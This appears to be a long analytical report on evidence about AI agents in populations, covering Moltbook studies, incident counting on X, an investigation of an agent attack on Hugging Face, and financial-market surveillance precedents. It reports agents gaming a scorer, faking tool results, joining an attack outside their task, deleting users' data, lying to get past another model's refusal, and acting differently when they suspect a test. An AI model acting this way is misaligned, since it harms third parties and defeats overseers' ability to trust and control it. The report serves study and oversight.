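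This measure can be misleading. Suppose an agent posts once a day for ten days, and its third post gets the most upvotes, on the day Moltbook is busiest. Seven of its ten posts come after that one, a share of 0.7, although its pace never changed. Activity on Moltbook did peak early, so this could have happened to many agents.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether rewards changed what agents wrote about. They split each agent's history into blocks of, for example, ten posts and picked out the highest- and lowest-scoring 30%. They then measured whether the next block was closer in meaning to the high-scoring posts and further from the low-scoring ones. Repeating the calculation with randomly shuffled scores gave almost the same results.

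The study also compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. Its later posts became no more similar to that post than to a random one from the same day.

Both studies could be right, because Feng and colleagues measure how much agents post, while Li and colleagues measure what they post about. But Li and colleagues' evidence is stronger, because their shuffled scores show what chance alone would produce and Feng and colleagues have no such comparison.

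Agents may pass content on even when a study finds no average effect. An agent that copied a malicious instruction into one of its next 20 posts would barely change the average meaning of those posts. Searching for the instruction itself would be a better way to detect that kind of spread.

Feng and colleagues also report that agents follow local norms. They grouped similar posts within 189 communities and had a language model judge whether each group showed a clear convention. At least one group did in 130 of the communities. To check the model, they used messages from a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, which have a fixed format that simple software can recognise. The model and the software agreed almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a rigid format, but weaker evidence that it can recognise looser conventions such as tone.

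Some agents objected to the same scheme. On 9 February, mbc-20 messages made up 96% of all posts, and over the month they spread into 47 of 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the messages in the 160 communities, of which 305 were complaints. Manik and Wang (2026) also report selective social regulation in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*. Posts with risky instructions drew more norm-enforcing replies than neutral posts did.

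These replies don't show that the agents developed norms on Moltbook, because language models learn from human forums, where people often complain about spam. The complaints may also have had little effect, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had a downvote.

### Religions, governments and few replies

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days and reported that the agents developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. The study identified these by searching for keywords, and governance had 99,952 matches. The matches show that agents used words associated with governance, but not that any agent could make a rule others had to follow. The best-known religion, Crustafarianism, had a community with 153 posts and 51 subscribers.

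Their own network analysis shows little sign of a society among the agents. Only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions, and 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. Zhang and colleagues call this an "illusion of sociality".

The other studies found similarly low shares, with 3.3% in the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues covered and 2.9% in *MoltNet*. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite figures of 22% to 60% for human platforms. The researchers therefore disagree much more about whether Moltbook has a society than about the measurements.

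The measurements can still mislead if they cover different sets of discussions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of discussions were flat, meaning no comment received a reply. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that only 13.2% were flat, but they counted only discussions with at least 25 comments. A discussion with a single comment is always flat, and the median discussion in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had two participants. Large discussions on Moltbook have replies to replies, but these chains rarely go deeper than seven comments.

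Zhang and colleagues also report that posts they classed as attacks scored six times as high on average as other posts, which would mean that the platform rewards attacks. The four highest-scoring attack posts, which urged agents to break free of human control or were similar, scored between 585,886 and 730,718. Based on the study's averages, these four posts received more than half of all the points given to attack posts.

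Those scores are almost certainly not honest votes, because the dataset contains only 27,269 agents. One post from the same period described a flaw in the voting system and included code to exploit it. The highest score in Gautam and colleagues' archive is 8,014, so Moltbook may have corrected the totals later. Three of the four posts also came from accounts that another study, *The Moltbook Illusion*, attributes to a single operator, so the agents' apparent taste for attacks may have been largely one person's work.

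### What changed when the instructions changed

Moltbook's instruction files had the strongest influence on agents that any of these studies found. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 41 archived copies of the files and compared agents' behaviour before and after six changes.

On 8 February, Moltbook limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. On 14 February, it banned cryptocurrency promotion in its largest community, and the daily number of such posts there fell by 83%. Advice had much less effect. The files encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the checklist that agents carried out, which did not include voting.

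These comparisons have no control group, since every agent received each change at about the same time. Other things were changing too. After the cryptocurrency ban, posts of all kinds became less frequent, so the share of cryptocurrency posts in that community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. The drop in first-day actions is more convincing, because it was sudden and large and affected the agents the rule covered.

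An observer who saw only the posts might have attributed some of these shifts to agents adapting to one another. Anyone who studies a public platform should therefore keep copies of its instructions along with the agents' posts.

### Separating agents from the people prompting them

In its first days, Moltbook became famous for agents that appeared to claim consciousness, start religions, invent secret languages and plot against humans. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examines whether the agents behind these stories had acted on their own.

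The method relies on the regular schedule of OpenClaw agents, which in the first week checked Moltbook every four hours or more. An agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who tells it to post now breaks the rhythm. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the times of an account's posts and calculate the gaps between them.
2. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. This ratio is the coefficient of variation.
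3. Class the account as autonomous if the ratio is below 0.5, as human-influenced if it is above 1, and as unclear in between.
4. Find the earliest post about each viral story and look up the class of the account that wrote it.

Suppose one account's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.6, so the ratio is 0.16 and the account counts as autonomous. Another account's gaps are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 and 4 hours. The mean is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 5.2, so the ratio is 1.3 and the account counts as human-influenced.

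Li applied this to 14 days of data. Of the 55,932 agents, 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum for classification. Of these, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% unclear.

Moltbook's shutdown after a security breach made it possible to check the classes. The site was offline for about 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. If the classes were right, agents with attentive owners should have returned first. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

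In an earlier version of the paper, Li gave details of the six viral stories:

| Viral story | Timing of the first account to post it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are conscious | Irregular | 84.6% of mentions were in posts, not replies |
| Crustafarianism | Very irregular | The founding post advertised 63 open places for "prophets" |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular | Promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28.0% of all posts after the shutdown |
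| Manifestos against humans | Unclear | They fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.14% after it |
| Posts about "my human" | Too few posts to classify | Moltbook's own instruction file suggested the phrase |
| Secret languages | Too few posts to classify | Their frequency hardly changed after the shutdown |

With more data, the later version linked four of the six stories to accounts with irregular timing or to content that faded after the restart. It traced another to the platform's instructions and found mixed evidence for the sixth. None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account.

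### How far the timing test can be trusted

That last result is weaker than it sounds. Only about 15% of the classified accounts were autonomous, so six first authors picked at random from those accounts would include no autonomous ones 37% of the time. The search for first authors was also crude. For the consciousness story, the keywords included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Its author may have had nothing to do with the posts that later went viral.

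Irregular timing is also a poor sign of human involvement. On 5 February, Moltbook changed the interval between agents' checks from four hours to 30 minutes. Suppose an agent posted at every check, with ten four-hour gaps followed by 40 half-hour gaps. Its ratio would be about 1.2, so the test would class it as human-influenced even though it had followed its instructions perfectly.

Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active at the end of their study. Of these, 99 acted at irregular intervals, but typically every few minutes or faster, in bursts that no person could have typed.

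The shutdown causes a similar problem. An agent that posts every four hours and misses 44 hours has one gap of about 48 hours. If it also has 20 normal gaps, its ratio is about 1.5. Any account that posted before and soon after the shutdown would tend to look irregular for this reason alone, and the steps Li lists in the earlier version don't include removing the gap. The 87.7% figure may therefore be partly an artefact of the method.

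Li's results became less consistent as the data grew. In the earlier version, accounts with irregular timing were more likely to have owners with no followers and to post promotional content, which Li treated as independent support for the method. In the later version, neither the owners' profiles nor the content was significantly associated with timing, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from the shutdown.

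Li also acknowledges that there is no set of posts, labeled as autonomous or prompted, for testing the method. Researchers could fix this by running their own agents on the platform, prompting half of them by hand, and counting how many the method classifies correctly.

Better evidence against the viral stories comes from investigators who found that the exposed database let people post as any agent. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, also found that several of the most viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist. The stories therefore can't be used as evidence of what agents do on their own, though nobody has shown that a person prompted each one.

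The timing of posts is more useful for finding accounts under common control. Li found four accounts that wrote 32% of all comments. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and almost all of their activity fell on 5 February. Independent agents would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. After Moltbook intervened, the four accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5%.

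### Could a test have predicted any of this?

None of these studies compares its findings with a forecast from a test run before Moltbook's launch. The closest comparison is with the naming game of Ashery and colleagues, in which most populations quickly settled on one letter. On Moltbook, by contrast, when Li, Li and Zhou posted questions asking agents to name influential accounts or posts, the agents reached no consensus and often referred to ones that didn't exist.

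Incentives probably explain the difference, because a Moltbook agent gains nothing by agreeing with another. A developer who used the naming game to forecast behaviour on Moltbook would have expected far more convergence than occurred.

A modest test could have predicted some effects of the instruction files. When agents began checking every 30 minutes, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, because posts grew faster than comments. A simulation of a few hundred agents following the new file would probably have shown this.

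A test would have been much less likely to predict the token scheme that filled the site on 9 February or the four accounts that wrote a third of the comments. People outside Moltbook caused both, for their own reasons. A tester could include simulated spammers, but would have to guess what methods real spammers would use.

Public observation also misses some of what agents do. Gautam and colleagues found 9,247 posts that matched known patterns of prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent follow a stranger's instructions. They can't tell how many agents obeyed, because an agent may leak its owner's files without posting anything. OpenAI's message-board test measured whether agents complied with instructions, but not how many agents those instructions would reach. Comments on public posts give a rough idea of how many agents read each one, so combining the two kinds of evidence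 could help estimate how far an instruction would spread.

### What Moltbook can show about other platforms

Low reciprocity among agents on Moltbook is no reason to expect low reciprocity among agents in a marketplace. Moltbook's agents share a framework and a set of instructions, and most have no task whose result matters to their owners. Marketplace agents have money at stake and must reply to each other to complete a sale.

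The platform's overall statistics may transfer better, but they are less informative. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that the rate of new comments on a post falls roughly in inverse proportion to its age, as researchers had found for human activity on Twitter. This shared pattern probably comes from how feeds present new material, so it can't help detect unusual behaviour by agents.

Even on Moltbook, early findings go out of date quickly. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had gone silent by two days before the end of the 40-day study. Zhang and colleagues studied a nine-day period, and most of the agents active then had left by March.

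### Code, decoys and tools

Agents also leave traces on GitHub, where developers propose changes to shared code as pull requests. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes a collection of more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents. The agents worked faster than people, but maintainers accepted their changes less often. Unlike Moltbook, GitHub provides an outside judgement of each contribution, since maintainers decide whether to accept it. The count of agent pull requests is probably too low, since a person can submit an agent's code under their own name.

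Researchers can also set out decoys. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, ran servers that looked easy to hack, hid instructions in them that only a language model would be likely to follow, and measured how fast each visitor replied. In about three months they recorded more than 8 million attacks, of which eight looked like the work of AI agents. A decoy gives a clear signal because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. However, it catches only agents that attack that kind of server, and newer agents may recognise the trap.

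Public catalogues of the tools agents use are a third source. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined about 177,000 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use. The rest went to tools that only read or analyse information.

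That suggests more agents can affect one another, for example by editing files that other agents read. But the study estimates use largely from downloads, and one download may be used for many tasks or none. It also leaves out private tools, which companies probably prefer for their most sensitive work.

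## Incident reports and investigations of agent failures

Many agent failures happen in one person's inbox or inside a company's network and leave no trace on a public platform, so outsiders learn of them only if someone reports them. Researchers can count these reports to see whether failures are becoming more common, or investigate one failure to find out how it happened.

### Counting reports on X

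People whose AI systems do something alarming often post a screenshot. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected such posts from X for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what users or developers intend. They also counted behaviour that might lead to scheming, such as ignoring an instruction to stop. Their method has four stages:

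1. **Collection.** Software searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. It found 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.
2. **Pre-screening.** A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant and kept borderline ones, which left 183,420.
3. **Scoring.** A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Its instructions were to choose the lower score when in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
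4. **Removal of duplicates.** Software grouped posts that seemed to describe the same event, and the researchers checked the larger groups by hand. This left 698 incidents.

The last stage matters because 112 posts were about the same story, in which an agent deleted a user's emails. But the software also wrongly merged six posts from six different users about Claude deleting data, and the researchers had to separate them.

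Shaffer Shane and colleagues sometimes call the 183,420 posts transcripts, which is an overstatement. The posts had only passed a filter that kept anything doubtful, and fewer than one in 200 scored 5 or more.

When useful reports are this rare, small scoring errors matter a lot. If the scorer wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 400, about half of the 895 would be mistakes. The scorer agreed with two human reviewers about as well as they agreed with each other, but the researchers checked this on only 52 posts. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant and the scorer had made no mistakes, its error rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. Most of the incidents also only just qualified. Of the 698, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility.

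Individual cases are still useful because one credible report is enough to show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In several other cases, a model treated a real conversation as a test and adjusted its answers.

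### What the rise shows

The study found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed pre-screening increased only 1.7-fold, so more general discussion of the subject doesn't explain the rise.

Scoring mistakes probably don't explain the increase either. Suppose all 65 incidents in the first month were mistakes and the scorer kept making them at the same rate per post. With 1.7 times as many posts, it would have made about 110 mistakes in the last month, far fewer than the 319 incidents counted. The trend is therefore more reliable than the total number of incidents.

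But the count could have risen without agents behaving any worse, because it also depends on how much work people give agents and how often users post good evidence of misbehavior. If people gave agents 3.5 times as much work and users became 1.4 times as likely to post a screenshot, the count would rise 4.9-fold even if agents misbehaved at the same rate. Both changes are plausible, since OpenClaw and several models built for agent work came out during those five months, and a story that produced 112 posts may have encouraged other people to share their own.

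Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations without a denominator. Companies such as Anthropic can count their own agents' sessions, but they don't know which sessions led to a post on X.

The centre has kept counting incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory, which reported over 300 in July 2026. That is close to the count for the study's last month, so the steep rise seems to have levelled off, if the method stayed the same. This could mean that agents had become safer, or that people had stopped posting about incidents such as deleted folders. Drug regulators face the same problem when they interpret voluntary reports.

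### News databases and missing group failures

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor are older sources that rely heavily on news coverage. Editors review reports that people submit to the AI Incident Database, while the OECD's monitor gathers news articles automatically, which should make it faster once a story is out. Both are likely to miss failures that no journalist covers.

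Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that news coverage favours emotive stories and serious harm, and that reports can take days, weeks or months to enter a database. They found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents they identified. They had a reason to stress these weaknesses because they were proposing an alternative, but their point about speed is hard to dispute. The EU AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, whereas a post on X is visible within minutes.

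Reports on X probably over-represent coding agents because many of its users are technology professionals, and people who work under confidentiality rules can't post what they see. News databases may do better on a failure that affects thousands of people slightly, because a journalist can interview many of them, while a screenshot usually shows one user's conversation.

Most of the cases that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe therefore involve one agent and its user, but a few involve two agents. In one, Google's Gemini refused Claude Code's request to transcribe a video, so Claude Code falsely claimed the request was meant to help people with hearing impairments. None of the published examples resembles a price spiral, and the method would be unlikely to find one because it looks for agents that act against their users' wishes.

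The method also excludes incidents that happen during tests, so it would probably leave out the Hugging Face attack. If it did include the attack, it would count hundreds of agents acting together as one incident, the same as a single deleted folder.

### How isolated agents became a group

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, each in its own sandbox, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

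Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

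ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents given such tasks looked more widely for ways to cheat. All the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and late on 8 July one of them left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the service.

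Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But agents had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. Much of their later activity was therefore an attempt to get past a check that OpenAI's version didn't have. The empty file in the AI Village had a similar effect, because in both cases agents kept finding the same false belief in a place they all read.

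The agents also divided up the work. One agent, which had a much larger budget than the agent that started the board, sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this agent. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Testing one agent alone couldn't reveal this behaviour, because it would have no other agents to help.

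The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, one agent showed that it could extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and by that afternoon most of the agents then using the board had joined the attack. About 700 agents took part in total. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. Agents often recognised in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group.

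Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Who noticed, and from which records

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, on the same day as the METR and Redwood investigation. With Hugging Face's own account, it gives this sequence:

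| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | Record | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | Activity by agents, including use of a message board and forbidden internet access | Agents were still using message boards a month later |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Alert about unusual network activity | They traced it to ExploitGym agents and a message board, and let the test continue |
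| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Alert after heavy agent traffic brought down the package service | They replaced the service, which erased the messages, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | Security data that a language model had sorted | It cut off the agents' access |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Alert about unusual activity in its own systems | It began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |
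| 20 July | Both companies | Credentials that appeared in both investigations | OpenAI stopped the test |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July, OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that its own investigation had turned up OpenAI's server name.

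This incident is an example of the population-scale monitoring gap, here between just two organisations. Hugging Face could see the attack but not who was behind it, while OpenAI had records of the agents but hadn't connected them to the attack. Once they compared notes, they needed only a few matching details to link the agents to the attack. They might have done so on 17 July if they had exchanged those details then.

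OpenAI's internal response was also slow. Its staff had known about a message board since May, and on 27 June they linked one to the test that later produced the attack. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the board or its significance in early July. It accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Better detection wouldn't have fixed this, because the people who saw the warning signs decided to carry on.

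Even so, OpenAI was relying on side effects to detect contact between agents. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July concerned network traffic, an outage and unusual account activity, not the contact itself. Unlike agents in a marketplace, agents meant to be isolated should exchange no messages, so an alarm triggered by the first message would have produced few false alarms. But it would have had to monitor the channel the agents were using, and they found several.

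### What earlier tests had suggested

ExploitGym couldn't have revealed the group behaviour to OpenAI, because it scores each agent on its own task. The clearest warning came during training on 12 May, when an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found similar notes the next day and began adding their own.

OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Axios reports that agents sometimes received rewards in training after using unintended methods, which can reinforce that behaviour. These facts might have prompted a group test of what such agents would do when given impossible tasks and a shared place to write.

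A small group test might well have found nothing. Agents independently started at least two message boards on 8 July. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents (it has withheld the exact number), that is about one board per 10,000 agents. At that rate, only about one in 100 tests with 100 agents each would produce a board. The true tendency to start boards is probably stronger, since agents that find an existing board have no need to start another. OpenAI's message-board test, introduced after the attack, avoids the problem by planting the messages in advance.

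The attack is weaker evidence about released products. OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses in production would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues didn't assess this, but they think OpenAI's cyber safeguards would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

Other companies' agents have also reached real systems during tests before release. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed such cases in the weeks after the attack.

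### How much the investigators could establish

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between late July and mid-August. They had 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would make it look as if nearly every agent had joined the attack. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had selected because the agents had used the board. The investigators then traced 100 random messages back to their senders and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, which makes the 90% figure for participation fairly solid.

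The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, which is awkward because Sol was one of the two models involved. They found that Sol made errors a careful person would have avoided and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They noticed no deliberate deception but can't rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked tool results, which agents had produced while testing ways to mislead the scorer. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious.

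OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but the report is probably stronger evidence of what the agents did than of how well OpenAI handled it, which was outside the report's scope.

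The scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's argument that investigators should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Causes and rates

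An investigation can measure rates within one incident, such as the 90% of established board users that joined the attack, but not how often such incidents happen. Estimating that would require knowing how many other tests gave agents a shared service and impossible tasks without anything going wrong, and companies seldom publish those tests.

The investigation also does not separate the possible causes of the attack. The agents had impossible tasks, a shared place to write, a large budget and training that encouraged persistence, and any one of these may or may not have been necessary. The 4.9-fold rise in the count from X is hard to interpret for a similar reason, since agent use, reporting habits and the models themselves all changed at once.

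A controlled experiment could separate the causes of the attack. OpenAI could rerun the test in a properly closed environment, first with only solvable tasks, then with a separate package service for each agent, and compare how many agents made contact. It would have to use a different model or restore the original, because it deactivated the research model after the incident and restricted access to it. These were sensible safety measures, but they prevent outsiders from checking the most important explanation, that the model's training made the difference.

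To measure rates, developers could count contacts between supposedly isolated agents in every large test and publish the counts with the number of agents, even when there were no contacts. If OpenAI reported two boards among 20,000 agents and another company reported none among 50,000, researchers could start asking which differences in training or set-up mattered. Screenshots on X don't allow that comparison, because nobody knows how many agents produced them.

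## Precedent: surveillance of financial markets

Competing firms have used trading algorithms in share and futures markets for decades. These programs decide when, where and at what price to place orders. Most are much simpler than AI agents, but they also react to one another, mainly through prices, and their owners can't see inside each other's systems. Regulators require firms to test the algorithms, limit their initial use and monitor them, so markets are an example of how the three sources of evidence work together.

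### Europe's rules for trading algorithms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets the main European rules on algorithmic trading, and Britain kept a copy of them after leaving the EU. Before deploying or substantially updating a trading algorithm, a firm must establish clear methods for developing and testing it. The firm must test the algorithm away from its live systems, and check each year that those systems can handle twice the busiest traffic of the previous six months.

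The European Commission also requires controlled deployment, in which the firm sets limits in advance on the number of securities the algorithm may trade, the size of its orders and positions, and the number of exchanges it may use. Unlike a staged rollout, this mainly caps the damage the algorithm can do while its behavior is still uncertain.

Once the algorithm is live, the firm must check each order before sending it and monitor its trading in real time for signs of disorder. Under companion rules for exchanges, which Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, reproduces in its handbook, alerts should come within five seconds. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses.

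Testing is the weak part of this system for group behaviour, as it is for AI agents. Exchanges offer their members test facilities that can imitate a disorderly market but not the particular algorithms they will meet in live trading.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software rollout cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, reconstructed the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

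The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for small investors' orders that day. From 27 July, Knight installed new code for the programme on a few order-routing servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. The old code on that server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

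Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller orders and kept sending them until a counter showed that the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. On 1 August the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending small orders because the counter no longer stopped it. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight's losses came to about $10 million per minute.

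Installing the code in stages gave Knight no useful evidence, because the orders that triggered the fault didn't arrive until 1 August. An AI developer would learn equally little from a week without incidents if it installed a new version on a tenth of its servers but left the new feature off until launch day.

Knight's monitoring failed too. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The software displaying the positions didn't show the limit and couldn't block orders. While technicians looked for the cause, the system stayed connected to the market. At one point they tried the standard remedy for a bad release and removed the new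 code from the seven healthy servers, but the old version contained the fault, so those servers ran Power Peg as well.

A legal duty to monitor is weak evidence that a company monitors well. US rules already required brokers such as Knight to have controls against erroneous orders, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate about its controls in March 2012. But in reviewing them, Knight had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and had not considered what would happen if its order router malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live prices, and had fixed only the system involved.

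The fault was in the software of one firm, Knight, so it wasn't group behaviour, but it affected other traders in the market. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Some traders got better prices than they otherwise would have, and others got worse ones.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was an example of group behaviour. US share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their joint explanation, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, on 30 September. It focuses on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

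| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 pm | The E-mini price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 pm | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 pm | The futures exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price begins to recover |
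| 2:40 to 3:00 pm | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |

High-frequency traders are firms whose algorithms buy and sell within seconds and hold few positions for long. The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. If volume rose from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, the program's target would rise from 4,500 to 9,000, even if no new buyer had arrived.

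Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, compared trading during the crash with the three days before it and found that high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. A test of one of their algorithms on its own might have found nothing unusual, because the algorithm traded as usual while the market around it came under heavy selling pressure.

They could make this comparison because the E-mini trades on one exchange, whose records identify the account behind each trade. Shares trade on many venues, and nobody had a complete record. FINRA (2026), which oversees US brokers, recalls in a letter to the SEC that the agency concluded the available data were insufficient "to accurately or comprehensively reconstruct" the lists of waiting orders. Regulators therefore understood the futures side of the crash much better than the share side.

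The joint explanation took 147 days, and people still dispute parts of it. CME, the company that runs the futures exchange, objected that the fund's sale was a legitimate hedge and only a small part of the day's trading. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from home in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. The joint report had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but he had switched off his main program a few minutes before prices reached their lowest point. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin reconstructed the crash, found no evidence that such orders caused it, and blamed the large sale in a market that was already under strain. Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on a breakdown in the trading between markets that normally keeps the prices of futures and matching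 funds in line.

The main question is whether the fund's sale would have caused a crash on a calmer day. The fund had once taken more than five hours to complete a sale of this size, using methods that considered price and time as well as volume, which suggests that speed mattered. But even perfect records couldn't settle the question, because nobody can rerun 6 May with a slower program.

### Pausing a market without knowing what is wrong

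The exchange's software triggered the five-second pause automatically because the price was about to move too far, so the pause didn't depend on any of these explanations. It stopped the harm in the futures market more than four months before the regulators explained it. But the pause covered only the E-mini, and many of the worst share trades came afterwards on other venues.

US regulators have since introduced wider halts. If a share's price stays outside a band around its recent average, trading in that share stops for five minutes. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. Trading stops again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020.

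A badly designed trading halt can make a fall in prices worse, because traders who expect the market to close have a reason to sell before it does. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market that day and again on 7 January, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities suspended the scheme.

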